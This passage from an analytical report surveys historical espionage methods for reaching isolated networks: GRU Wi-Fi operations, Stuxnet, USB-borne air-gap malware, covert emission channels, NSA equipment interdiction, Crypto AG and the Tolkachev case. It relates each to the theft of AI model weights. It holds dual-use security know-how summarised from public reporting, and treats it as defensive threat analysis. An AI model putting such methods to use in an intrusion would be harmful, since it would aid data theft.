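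However, none of the four went to prison, whereas Xu was sentenced to 20 years. Countries usually send foreign spies with diplomatic passports home, partly because they want the same treatment for their own. Serebriakov has commanded Sandworm, the GRU unit behind attacks on Ukraine's power grid, since spring 2022, according to a WIRED report summarised in Synack's *Sandworm's kingpin, a CISA ransomware pilot and pandemic scams*. After his capture, the GRU could no longer send him abroad, but it could still use his skills in Russia.

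The hackers lose very little by comparison when a phishing message fails. On 4 August 2016 they sent one to 11 WADA employees, and about four clicked. On 8 August, the day the hackers registered two imitation web addresses, an account they used for such purchases received a request for 0.012684 bitcoin, then worth less than $10. An alert recipient can expose a web address or a server, but the hackers can replace both.

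The indictment also names Yermakov and two others who were not part of the travelling team, so working from Russia did not keep the hackers anonymous. But they are in little danger of arrest unless they leave the country. Denis Obrezko, an alleged hacker who used to work for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was arrested after travelling to Thailand. Eckel reports in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* that such arrests are rare.

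### The building across the street

In early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same unit got into the Wi-Fi of an organisation in Washington without sending anyone there. The hackers wanted data from people with expertise on Ukraine. The American security company Volexity investigated for a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*, and published its findings in November 2024.

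The hackers began by trying likely passwords on one of the organisation's online services, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*. Some were correct, but the service also required a second proof of identity, which the hackers did not have. The organisation's Wi-Fi required only a username and password, but the hackers needed a computer within radio range to use it.

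From Russia, the hackers reached the target's Wi-Fi by breaking into another organisation across the street. One of that organisation's computers was connected to its network by cable but also had a Wi-Fi adapter, which the hackers used to join the target's network with a password they had already guessed. They had also broken into a third organisation nearby, from which they could reach the other two by Wi-Fi. Volexity traced the connection to a wireless access point in a conference room with outside windows, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Russian Spies Jumped From One Network To Another Via Wi-Fi*.

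The hackers relied heavily on tools already on the computers, including one that comes with Windows, which they used to delete their files. Volexity could not identify them at first, but linked them to Unit 26165 after Microsoft described the group's methods in April 2024. According to Trellix, the hackers returned at least once through the guest Wi-Fi after the victim tried to remove them. How much they took is unclear from the published accounts.

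Volexity wrote that the method "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk of arrest. The hackers still needed a device near the target, but they used a neighbour's. If the victim had found it, the unit would have lost its access, but no officers would have been caught and no passports or travel records exposed.

The second login step is enough to explain why the hackers turned to the Wi-Fi. Trellix suggests that Russia adapted in this way because it had lost its best travelling team. The capture would certainly have made a trip to Washington less attractive, but the two operations were almost four years apart. They do show that the unit was willing to change its method when one way in was blocked. In Washington, the new method required a poorly protected neighbour with a suitable computer and a target whose Wi-Fi accepted a password alone.

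Trellix knew of no other Russian use of the technique and thought it too costly and risky for routine use, partly because it can require scouting on the ground and equipment nearby. That explanation does not fit the Washington case well, because the hackers used neither. The technique may be rare, or other victims may not have noticed it because the connection comes from an ordinary building nearby.

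### With and without wireless

Cutting a laboratory's internet connection would not have been enough to stop these methods if staff still used Wi-Fi inside the building. Phishing messages from Russia could no longer reach the network, but equipment in a car outside could still pick up its signal. The equipment in The Hague had a 4G connection, so it might also have given hackers in Moscow a way in. A neighbour's hacked computer could do the same for months and could also carry stolen files out. The hackers would still need a Wi-Fi password. In Washington they had found one by testing guesses on an online service, which an isolated laboratory would not have.

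Both operations would have failed against a network with no wireless equipment. Removing Wi-Fi adapters protects a network better than banning Wi-Fi, because the computer that the hackers used across the street was connected by cable but still had an adapter. Neither measure stops someone from carrying a device inside, such as the recorder that an engineer allegedly hid at OpenAI.

An air gap would have been impractical for the anti-doping agencies because their officials needed to reach athletes' records from hotels around the world. The GRU took advantage of this in Rio and Lausanne. AI developers link the chips in a training cluster by cable, so Wi-Fi operations threaten the cluster less than the laptops of the people who work on a model.

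### Later cases, to 2026

In August 2025 a 17-year-old allegedly walked past the Canadian embassy and the offices of the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust in The Hague carrying a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that finds nearby networks and intercepts data. His father said a pro-Russian hacker had recruited him on the messaging app Telegram, according to Dutch News' *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025). Police arrested him and another 17-year-old in September. Prosecutors declined to confirm a Russian connection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*.

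If the father is right, the recruiter took far less risk than the GRU did in 2018. A teenager hired online can tell the police little beyond what is on his phone. He probably lacks the skills of Morenets or Serebriakov, but he would not need them to map networks that someone else might attack later.

Russian hackers have also watched places without sending anyone there. In July 2026, Dutch intelligence agencies reported that Russian hackers had broken into internet-connected cameras, including a few along military routes in the Netherlands (NL Times, *Dutch spy agencies*, 2026). The cameras let Russia observe military transport and equipment on its way to Ukraine.

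## Natanz and the malware built to cross air gaps

Most of the thefts described so far relied on a live connection to the victim's computers. Iran's plant at Natanz enriched uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, and the computers that controlled them had no connection to the internet. But a program called Stuxnet reached those computers and made the centrifuges damage themselves. Iran lost an estimated thousand centrifuges, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel were responsible.

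Stuxnet was sabotage. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its final goal as reprogramming industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and hiding the changes from the operators. Stuxnet is an imperfect guide to theft because a saboteur doesn't need to get anything back out of the building.

### What the code shows

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the machine's name, network and address to a log, and the next copy of the worm carried the whole log with it. Researchers at the security company Symantec used these logs to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had hit between June 2009 and May 2010, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). The logs also contradicted an earlier story that the worm had escaped from Natanz, because they showed that all the infections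 had begun outside the plant, according to Grooten's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014).

*Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, named the five firms. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. Such firms were a sensible place to start because their engineers were likely to visit plants like Natanz or exchange files with them. Kaspersky thought the plan had probably worked, but the logs do not show who carried the worm into the plant. It may have been a contractor who did not know that their laptop or memory stick was infected.

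The attackers may not have used memory sticks to infect the contractors. The 2009 version infected its first computer a few hours after its programmers finished it, almost certainly too soon for anyone to have carried it to Iran by hand. In March 2010 the attackers infected one of the five firms again with a newer version, which spread to Iran's largest steelmaker and from there around the world. This uncontrolled spread led to its discovery. By the end of September it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran.

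McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that an older version was in circulation by November 2007 and that its programmers may have begun work two years earlier. It closed valves at Natanz to damage the centrifuges. It spread more discreetly, only through project files from Step 7, the Siemens software for programming industrial controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5* explains that those files could travel on a removable drive or by e-mail between colleagues. The code therefore shows how this version could have entered the plant but does not identify who brought it in.

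### Two accounts of a recruited engineer

News reports have given two accounts of how the malware got into Natanz, both based largely on anonymous sources. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. He first supplied information that helped the programmers tailor the malware to the plant. Later, posing as a mechanic, he either installed it from a USB stick or infected another engineer's computer, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*. One of Yahoo's four intelligence sources called the mole "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz", The Times of Israel reported.

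In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a different man, Erik van Sabben. He was a Dutch engineer at a transport company in Dubai who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD reportedly recruited him in 2005. One source said he had installed a water pump at Natanz with Stuxnet on it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Ralph Langner, who had analysed the malware closely, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack.

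The two accounts disagree on the engineer's nationality and on how he delivered the program. They could describe two people, or one person whose identity the earlier sources disguised. Langner's objection seems right about the pump itself, since Stuxnet ran on Windows computers. But someone installing a pump might also bring a laptop or a memory stick, and a source who was not a technician could easily have confused that device with the pump, though this is only a guess.

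If van Sabben entered Natanz in 2007, the only known version he could have brought was the early one. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher in Rotterdam, told IO+ that this version needed physical access to the plant, by USB stick or possibly a pump. Newer versions infected the contractors two years later. A recruited agent may therefore have delivered the early version, and unwitting contractors the later ones. The evidence for the contractors' role is much stronger, because anyone with a copy of the worm can check its log.

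How much van Sabben knew is also unclear. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), De Volkskrant found that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation, though his family recalled that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack. Someone who knowingly takes on one task for a service can be used for another without realizing it.

### Why theft needs a return journey

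Stuxnet could do its damage after crossing into the plant once, because its programmers had written its instructions in advance and it did not have to send anything back out. Writing those instructions required detailed knowledge of the plant, which makes the 2019 report's claim about an informant plausible. Later versions of Stuxnet also stole Step 7 project data from the computers they infected.

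Malware built to steal data has to carry it out of the isolated network. The simplest kind has a fixed task, such as copying every Word document to the next USB drive that someone plugs in. If the valuable files turn out to be in another format, its operators cannot change the task. A two-way channel solves this by using the same drive repeatedly to carry commands in and results out. Fanny, a program from the Equation Group, a hacking group that researchers link to the NSA, worked this way. It stored a description of the isolated network in a hidden part of the drive and sent it to its operators when someone used the drive on an online computer. The operators could put commands in the same hidden space for the drive to carry back, according to *Unraveling Shadows* (2024).

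Each exchange with Fanny had to wait for an employee to carry the right drive between two computers. The delay could be an hour or several months, and the hackers had no control over it.

### ESET's seventeen

The most systematic evidence comes from *Jumping the air gap*, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). ESET gathered the published findings of more than ten organisations and did some further analysis to settle technical details. It looked for frameworks, its term for sets of malware that could communicate covertly between an isolated computer and an attacker, in both directions or only outwards. It found 17 from a period of about 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020.

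All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a newly inserted drive. About half could only send information out. Many exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, a researcher on the study told Dark Reading (*USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*). Isolated computers are prone to missing such fixes because somebody has to carry each update to them.

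ESET classified the frameworks by how they operated outside the air gap. In most, which it called "connected", the hackers first infected an online computer at the target, usually by ordinary means such as a malicious e-mail, and the malware then infected drives plugged into that computer. If an administrator downloads a software installer and carries it on such a drive to the isolated machines, the malware goes with it. The hackers can do this from their own country, without the administrator knowing.

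The rarer "offline" frameworks involved no online computer. ESET inferred that they needed an operator or collaborator on site to prepare the drive, and often to plug it in and collect it afterwards. The Hacker News (2021) gives three examples: Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron. The first two are known only from leaked CIA documents, and ESET had no samples of them. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of attacks on isolated networks, describes Brutal Kangaroo as starting from a hacked online computer, so it may not belong in this group. Of the three, researchers have found only ProjectSauron on victims' computers. There is therefore little public evidence that spies have used knowing insiders to plant data-stealing malware behind air gaps.

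ESET's count does not show that such insiders are rare, because it covered malware and a knowing employee may not need any. Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu bureau officer, asked an engineer to copy files to a portable drive. ESET's count would not include an employee who did the same on an isolated network.

The study has a larger limitation, which ESET acknowledges. Security companies find new malware mainly through reports that their software sends back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Discovery can take years, as it did with USBStealer, which researchers attribute to APT28, the GRU unit whose officers the Dutch caught in The Hague. The earliest sample dates from 2005, but nobody described the malware publicly until 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. The finding that every framework used USB drives is solid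 for the malware researchers have found, but it is weaker evidence about operations they have missed, particularly any that left no trace on an online Windows computer.

### GoldenJackal and other later finds

More examples have appeared since the study. In June 2023 the security company Check Point described WispRider, which spreads on USB drives and can get into isolated systems. That August, Kaspersky reported malware for the same purpose and attributed it to the Chinese group APT31, according to *RAMBO* (2024).

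In 2024 ESET published an unusually detailed account of GoldenJackal, a group that had used tools for reaching isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024 the group used an entirely new set of tools in repeated attacks on a government organisation in an EU country. ESET thought it remarkable that one group had built two such toolsets in five years. ESET could not say which country, if any, the group worked for, although a phrase in the code hinted that its programmers spoke Russian.

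At the embassy, the operation depended on staff moving the same USB drive back and forth between online and isolated computers. On an online computer the hackers had already infected, malware copied itself to the drive, probably disguised as one of the user's own folders. When the user opened the fake folder on an isolated computer, the malware installed itself and wrote a description of that computer to the drive. When the drive was back in the online computer, the malware sent the description to the hackers' server and received further programs. The next time someone took the drive to the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone clicking on anything. The drive would have carried stolen files out on a later trip.

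That makes at least two journeys in each direction before the hackers received any documents. ESET never found the component that spread the malware to the drive or the one that must have copied files from the isolated computer, and it could not trace how the hackers first got in. The tools were clearly meant to carry files across the air gap, but they do not show how many of the embassy's secrets crossed it, if any.

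### Sound, light, heat and radio

Academic researchers have shown many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a drive, and Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has been the most prolific. In these methods, called covert channels, malware on the computer makes a component vary its noise, temperature, light or radio emissions in a pattern that a nearby receiver decodes.

These methods send data slowly. The radio methods in *COVID-bit* (2022), which uses a computer's power supply, and *RAMBO*, which uses its memory chips, reached about 1,000 bits a second. At that speed, one megabyte takes over two hours, and the 65 gigabytes that Su Bin's partners claimed to have taken from Boeing would take more than 16 years. Methods based on sound are slower. *SmartAttack* (2025), which uses a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound from a computer's speaker, reached up to 50 bits a second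 over about six metres. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), which uses noise from a screen, reached about 20 bits a second. BitWhisper, which heats one computer so that a neighbouring computer's temperature sensors detect the change, sends at most eight bits an hour, so an eight-character password would take at least eight hours.

The faster methods can carry a password or an encryption key, which could be worth more than a large file if the thief already has the encrypted data. Most drawings and source code are too big, and the weights of an advanced AI model are far bigger.

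Covert channels also depend on access gained by other means. The malware has to be on the isolated computer already, an assumption that researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev state in their slides. The receiver has to be within range, usually a few metres, which means hacking an employee's phone or watch or placing a device in or near the room. A spy with that much access may find it simpler to copy the data onto a memory stick.

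ESET found no actual or suspected use of such a channel among its 17 frameworks. It noted alleged sightings elsewhere, but no one had published an analysis of them that others could check. The lack of confirmed cases deserves some caution, because governments have long kept related techniques secret, including side-channel attacks that require no malware. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo of RAND said that several countries knew around the time of the Second World War that electronic equipment leaks information through its radio emissions, but that the first open research on this appeared only in 1985.

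Nevo also described a USB cable, sold to the public for $180, that would avoid the low speeds. A radio hidden in the cable gives an attacker a continuous link to the computer it is plugged into. Nevo had seen no reports of spies using one. An intelligence service could get a similar result by altering equipment before delivery.

### How often, by whom and with whose help

Adding the later finds to ESET's 17 gives about 20 known toolsets in roughly two decades. That count can't show how many networks were breached, because one toolset may have been used against dozens of targets and some may never have worked. Published reports often say that malware "targets" isolated systems without establishing that it got in. One example is NetSec.News' *Another Malware Variant Identified that Targets Air-Gapped Networks*, about a tool aimed at the armed forces of Taiwan and the Philippines.

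Besides Natanz, the best-documented breach of a named victim is the 2008 breach of the American military. According to *ETHERLED* (2022), a foreign intelligence service supplied infected memory sticks to a base. Someone plugged one into a laptop connected to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The malware, Agent.btz, spread to classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Many researchers blame Turla, a Russian group, though ESET notes that others are unconvinced.

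ESET attributed all the frameworks to advanced persistent threats, or state-grade hacking groups. Researchers have linked individual tools to China, Russia and the United States, and some to DarkHotel, a group that *Dark Reading* describes as South Korean. The frameworks take time and money to build, and *SecurityWeek* reports that most fell out of use soon after they were exposed.

In every well-understood case, a person carried the malware across the gap, usually without knowing it. Hackers working entirely from abroad can therefore get into an isolated network this way, but only if its staff move drives between it and online computers. Restricting USB drives, and checking the few that must cross, would have obstructed all 17 frameworks.

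An isolated training cluster would still need such crossings, because its developers would have to bring in training data and take out the finished model. Nevo pointed out that people commonly use USB sticks for this. Malware that came in with the data could get the weights out the same way. Nevo still thought an air gap made theft much harder, because the attacker would have to write more complicated malware and then wait for the next drive.

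## American interdiction of equipment and the Crypto AG company

Staff at an isolated site can refuse memory sticks from strangers, but they eventually have to install a new server or router. An intelligence service that alters this equipment before delivery can get the staff to carry its implant inside. The best evidence concerns American agencies, because so many of their internal documents have leaked. The NSA intercepted individual shipments, while the CIA went further and secretly owned a company that made cipher machines.

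### Parcels on their way to Syria

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the NSA's newsletter article on planting beacons in diverted parcels, four years after an official wrote it. His copy did not include the name of the buyer whose beacon called back after several months. Der Spiegel published a fuller copy in January 2015, which identified the buyer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, a state company that had ordered the devices for its internet backbone.

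The agency had not known that Syria's mobile network also used this backbone. NSA hackers began using the altered device to collect call records automatically, including subscribers' locations. They then reached the records of other mobile networks in the region and a switch that gave them the content of calls. The Salt Typhoon hackers later took similar records from American companies by breaking into poorly maintained routers, without intercepting any shipments.

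The official ranked interdiction among the hacking unit's "most productive operations", but did not say how many parcels staff had opened or how many beacons never sent a signal back. A 2013 slide describes a second operation. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reports that, at an overseas location, the NSA intercepted equipment that a target had ordered from a Chinese manufacturer for a network carrying classified phone calls. Staff had first studied in detail how the target bought its hardware. The slide describes them as well placed for "future opportunities", which suggests that they had not yet collected much.

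Photographs published in 2014 showed NSA staff opening boxes of Cisco equipment. Cisco said it did not work with any government to alter its products, eWeek reported. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that such actions, if the allegations were true, would "undermine confidence in our industry", according to iTnews' *Cisco's Chambers urges Obama to curb NSA surveillance*. By March 2015 the company was sending some equipment to false addresses, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). A false address makes a particular customer's parcel harder to pick out, but it helps less if the agency is already reading the customer's purchasing e-mails.

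### Field staff at a listening agency

Diverting a parcel requires people on the ground. TAREX, the NSA's target exploitation programme, had staff in Germany, South Korea and Beijing, and others worked under cover at American embassies. According to the classification guide, NSA (2012), the NSA set the requirements, paid for the operations and directed them, while the human-intelligence services carried them out, partly under the US Army's legal authority.

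A 2004 briefing that The Intercept published alongside the guide describes the NSA working with American firms to make their encryption systems exploitable, and with foreign firms to do the same to other products. It also lists, among the agency's most sensitive secrets, facts about NSA personnel "under cover" in connection with specific commercial entities.

That phrase has received more attention than the evidence justifies. The briefing is marked as a draft, and it does not show whether the companies were American or foreign, whether the personnel held jobs there or only visited under a pretext, or whether any executive knew. The guide also does not explain what the staff in Beijing were doing. All three foreign postings were in countries with large makers of telecoms equipment, which may be the reason for them. None of the published documents describes how an officer got hold of a particular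 parcel, or whether a carrier or customs office helped.

### A cipher company with secret owners

The CIA and NSA had a much older arrangement with Crypto AG, a Swiss company based near Zug that sold machines governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies, soldiers and spies. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) tells the company's story using a 96-page internal CIA history and a German oral history of the operation.

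In 1951 Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell the best machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other buyers got older, weaker models, and the Americans compensated Hagelin for lost sales. The company lacked the expertise to move from mechanical to electronic machines, which gave the NSA a chance to do more. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model that the NSA had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names.

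The rigged machines had a mathematical weakness. An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message using a long stream of characters that looks random. In the rigged machines, the stream repeated itself often enough for NSA specialists with powerful computers to find the pattern, which could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. The agencies still had to intercept the message from the air or from a cable. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, but not all of them were victims, because the company also made secure versions for friendly governments. The documents name at least 62 customers.

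The CIA history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". It says that messages encrypted on Crypto machines at times made up roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded, including in the 1980s, and that 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic was readable. The 40 per cent is a share of what the NSA decoded, not of the world's diplomatic traffic. The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, distrusted the company and never bought from it. The CIA also wrote this history of its own operation, and Miller found that it gave few details of how anyone used the intelligence.

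*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), independently supports the main facts. It accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds provable errors in the history's details about Switzerland. It also established that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that the company exported weak devices. The CIA history stops in the mid-1990s, and Miller relied on current and former officials for the end of the operation in 2018, when the owners sold off the company's assets. The Swiss report helps fill part of this gap by describing how Swiss and American services cooperated over the company after 2001.

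### Keeping the engineers from noticing

The owners' hardest problem was their own workforce. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had apparently repaired the machines in Damascus. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". Caflisch and a colleague found that they could break one model with 100 characters of a message in both plain and encrypted form. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA. Managers intervened after 50 machines containing it had been built, and sold those machines to banks.

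In 1979 the CIA and BND recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as Crypto AG's scientific adviser. Widman met NSA and German specialists every six weeks and brought their designs back to the engineers, who did not feel able to challenge such an eminent colleague. The partners wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could pass off as mistakes if anyone found them.

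In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG, probably Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that the company was building weaknesses into its exports for German and American intelligence. According to GPDel, the army's signals office took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user manual. An ordinary customer had little chance of settling the question if a government laboratory could not do so with a specific allegation and a machine to examine.

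### What a parcel and a company each cost

Interdiction gives access only to the recipient of the intercepted equipment, so each new target requires another shipment. In Syria, that access turned out to include a national mobile network. Crypto AG's customers kept buying its equipment for decades, and the two agencies split the profits until the business declined in the 1990s. The French service DGSE reportedly used an approach between these two. From 2002 it supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services, and by 2004 it could read everything on them, according to an American intelligence wiki quoted by The Intercept, though the wiki's source had only indirect access.

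Controlling a supplier took far longer to arrange than interdicting a shipment. Sixteen years passed between Hagelin's dinner in Washington and the first electronic machine designed by the NSA. To interdict a shipment, staff have to learn of the order in time, open the box before the buyer notices it is missing, and then perhaps wait months for a signal.

The two methods also need different kinds of help. Interdiction requires someone to find out about the order and someone to divert it, but the manufacturer need not know. The Crypto AG operation required a willing founder, successive chief executives who knew the truth, Widman, and hundreds of employees who did not know. Some of those employees were put at risk. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a salesman who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided.

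A customer who finds one altered router can remove it and look for others like it, so the service might lose several implants. The CIA risked losing every Crypto AG customer at once if the company was exposed, but the actual damage was smaller. After Buehler spoke to the Swiss press, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, and the Germans, alarmed by the publicity, sold their share to the CIA in 1993. But Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Customers suspected the company but had no proof, and many governments were slow to replace equipment that seemed to work. The worst recorded damage from interdiction came when the method itself leaked, and Cisco suffered much of it.

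### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese military operatives had put malicious chips on motherboards during their manufacture in China for Supermicro, an American server company. The chips had supposedly given Chinese spies access to servers at more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. This would have been tampering at the factory rather than interdiction.

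Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they saw no reason to doubt the companies. Two people quoted by name in the article said they were also sceptical. Schneier, in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), argued that somebody would have produced a photograph of the chip by then, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. DSHR's Blog (2018), which gathered the technical criticism, found that experts agreed the details could not be correct but considered such implants feasible.

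Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article on the subject, *The Long Hack*, in 2021. The article mentions that Supermicro had told investors in 2019 about break-ins to its own computer networks, but those break-ins are not evidence that anyone added a chip to a circuit board.

Denials alone cannot settle such a question. In 1994 the chief executive of Crypto AG went on Swiss television and disputed charges that he knew to be true. According to the CIA history, he may have saved the operation by doing so. The evidence against the company also looked thin at the time. Swiss police questioned 21 people that year, and only two could describe any tampering, while the rest had heard rumours. The number of sources is therefore a poor test, because many people may be repeating what a few of them believe.

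The stronger objection to the Supermicro story is that nobody has publicly produced an altered board. If such boards had reached 30 companies, many engineers would have had access to them and a strong reason to examine them. A parliamentary inquiry and two intelligence services' own histories eventually proved the Crypto AG operation. Eight years after Bloomberg's article, no similar evidence supports its claims, so Supermicro does not belong in a count of known operations.

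### Getting in and getting out

None of the published documents shows that the United States used interdiction or Crypto AG to steal designs or source code. The NSA used interdiction to collect telephone records and calls from Syria, and the CIA used its company, Crypto AG, to obtain government messages. The same methods could work equally well for technical espionage.

An air gap would have stopped the beacon in the Syrian network from calling back, but it would not have kept the beacon out, because the company's own staff installed the device. The 2013 operation is harder to judge because the slide does not explain how the beacons would report back from the target, a "segregated" network of a kind that NSA (2013) staff classed as traditionally inaccessible.

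The NSA had been working for years on ways to reach isolated networks. According to its *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2007), a briefing on its hacking unit, one division developed such methods and worked with the FBI and human-source services to use them. The Intercept reported that a list of possible intern projects from the same year proposed attaching a short-range radio to a hard drive. The list does not show that the NSA ever built the device. It would have let an altered computer transmit data, but only to a nearby receiver, so the NSA would have had to combine interdiction with close access or get the data out another way, such as on a drive that staff carried between computers.

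Keeping a cipher machine in a locked room, unconnected to any computer, would not have protected Crypto AG's customers, because its messages still had to leave by radio or cable. The CIA therefore needed no hidden way to get the secrets out, but it could read only what the customers chose to send. Warner points out that devices that secured and transmitted information did not also store it until computers came along. An altered server can therefore expose files that nobody meant to send.

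A training cluster contains too many servers and switches for its owner to realistically take each one apart. An implant in one of them could be close to the model weights from the day the cluster starts up, but it would still have to get terabytes of data out of the building. Weak encryption could matter more when the developer moves the finished weights, because a thief who copied an encrypted drive in transit would need no implant in the cluster if the encryption was as poor as Crypto AG's.

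## Agents inside closed institutes: Tolkachev and East Germany's technology informants

Adolf Tolkachev was a systems designer at a Moscow institute that developed radar for military aircraft. He borrowed secret papers from its library, photographed them and handed the film to CIA officers in the street. The operation used no computer network, so it shows what a human source can achieve without hacking. Most of the public detail comes from Royden, who had spent four decades in the CIA and admired the operation.

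### A volunteer the CIA would not meet

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to a car with American plates at a Moscow petrol station, asked the driver in English if he was American, and left a note on the seat. By chance the driver was the head of the CIA's Moscow office. Headquarters told him not to reply. The KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent false volunteers to identify CIA officers and get them expelled, and the new Carter administration did not want a scandal just before its Secretary of State visited Moscow.

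Tolkachev tried three more times by May, and the CIA ignored him. He withheld his name and job in case a letter fell into the wrong hands, so the CIA could not tell whether he knew any secrets. In December he got a letter through with two typed pages on a Soviet aircraft's electronics. Headquarters still refused to meet him, because it had withdrawn two case officers from Moscow that year and did not want to lose another.

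In February 1978 the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, the subject of those two pages. That month Tolkachev passed on all but two digits of his telephone number. He then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with the missing digits on them while the CIA chief's wife drove past. On 1 March, in his seventh approach, he gave his name, address and employer. A CIA officer telephoned him four days later, but they did not meet until New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his first approach at the petrol station.

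Tolkachev called himself "a dissident at heart". The Soviet authorities had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp. Tolkachev also bargained hard over money, though Royden thought he wanted it mainly as proof that the CIA valued him. The agency agreed to pay him at least as much as the US president earned. It held most of the money for him, and by the end of 1983 the balance had passed a million dollars.

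### The library and the lunch hour

Tolkachev shared an open office with 24 people. The CIA first gave him a camera the size of a matchbox, which needed more light than the office had and was hard to hold still. Almost all the film he shot with it was unreadable, so he asked for an ordinary 35-millimetre camera. Staff could borrow any number of secret documents if they returned them by the end of the day. He carried them home under his coat at lunchtime, when his wife was at work and his son at school, and photographed them with the camera clamped to the back of a chair.

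The institute then changed its rules several times. Royden's figures show how much film Tolkachev handed over under each.

| Date of handover | Conditions at the time | Film handed over |
|---|---|---|
| October and December 1979 | Staff could take documents out of the building unnoticed | More than 150 rolls |
| February 1980 | Borrowers had to leave their building pass at the library | Four miniature cameras, about 400 frames |
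| June 1980 | The institute had dropped the pass rule | Almost 200 rolls |
| December 1981 and February 1982 | The pass rule was back | Several rolls, then more than a dozen |
| March and April 1983 | Staff had to hand in a new type of pass whenever they went out | More than a dozen rolls each time |
| November 1983 | A security investigation had frightened him | None |
| April 1984 | The CIA allowed him only miniature cameras | 96 frames |

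Under the pass rule, staff had to leave their building passes at the library while they had documents out, and the guards would not let anyone leave without a pass. Tolkachev therefore had to photograph documents in the men's toilet with the miniature cameras. The rule lasted only about two months the first time. Most of the staff were women who shopped at lunchtime, but the library closed for lunch, so they could not return their documents and get their passes back. The institute dropped the rule after they complained. Tolkachev's next delivery was his largest, with about 7,000 photographs if each roll held the usual 36 frames.

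During the first restriction, Tolkachev had suggested that the CIA forge a second pass for him to leave at the library, and the agency kept working on one in case the rule came back. Its technicians struggled to match the colour of the cover, and the forgery was still not right when the rule returned in 1981. By December 1982 he had used the forgery successfully, but the institute had since issued new passes, which made it useless. In the meantime he had got by on excuses, such as telling the library that his boss was still reading a document. When a case officer told him this was dangerous, he laughed and said that everything was dangerous.

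The drop after April 1983 followed a security investigation and was not due to the rules. That month security staff asked for the names of everyone with access to information on a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had given that information to the CIA only weeks earlier. He drove to his country house and burned his spying equipment. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him. The investigators did not identify him, and nobody has explained what prompted the investigation. He wanted to go back to photographing documents at home, but the CIA refused to give him another full-size camera.

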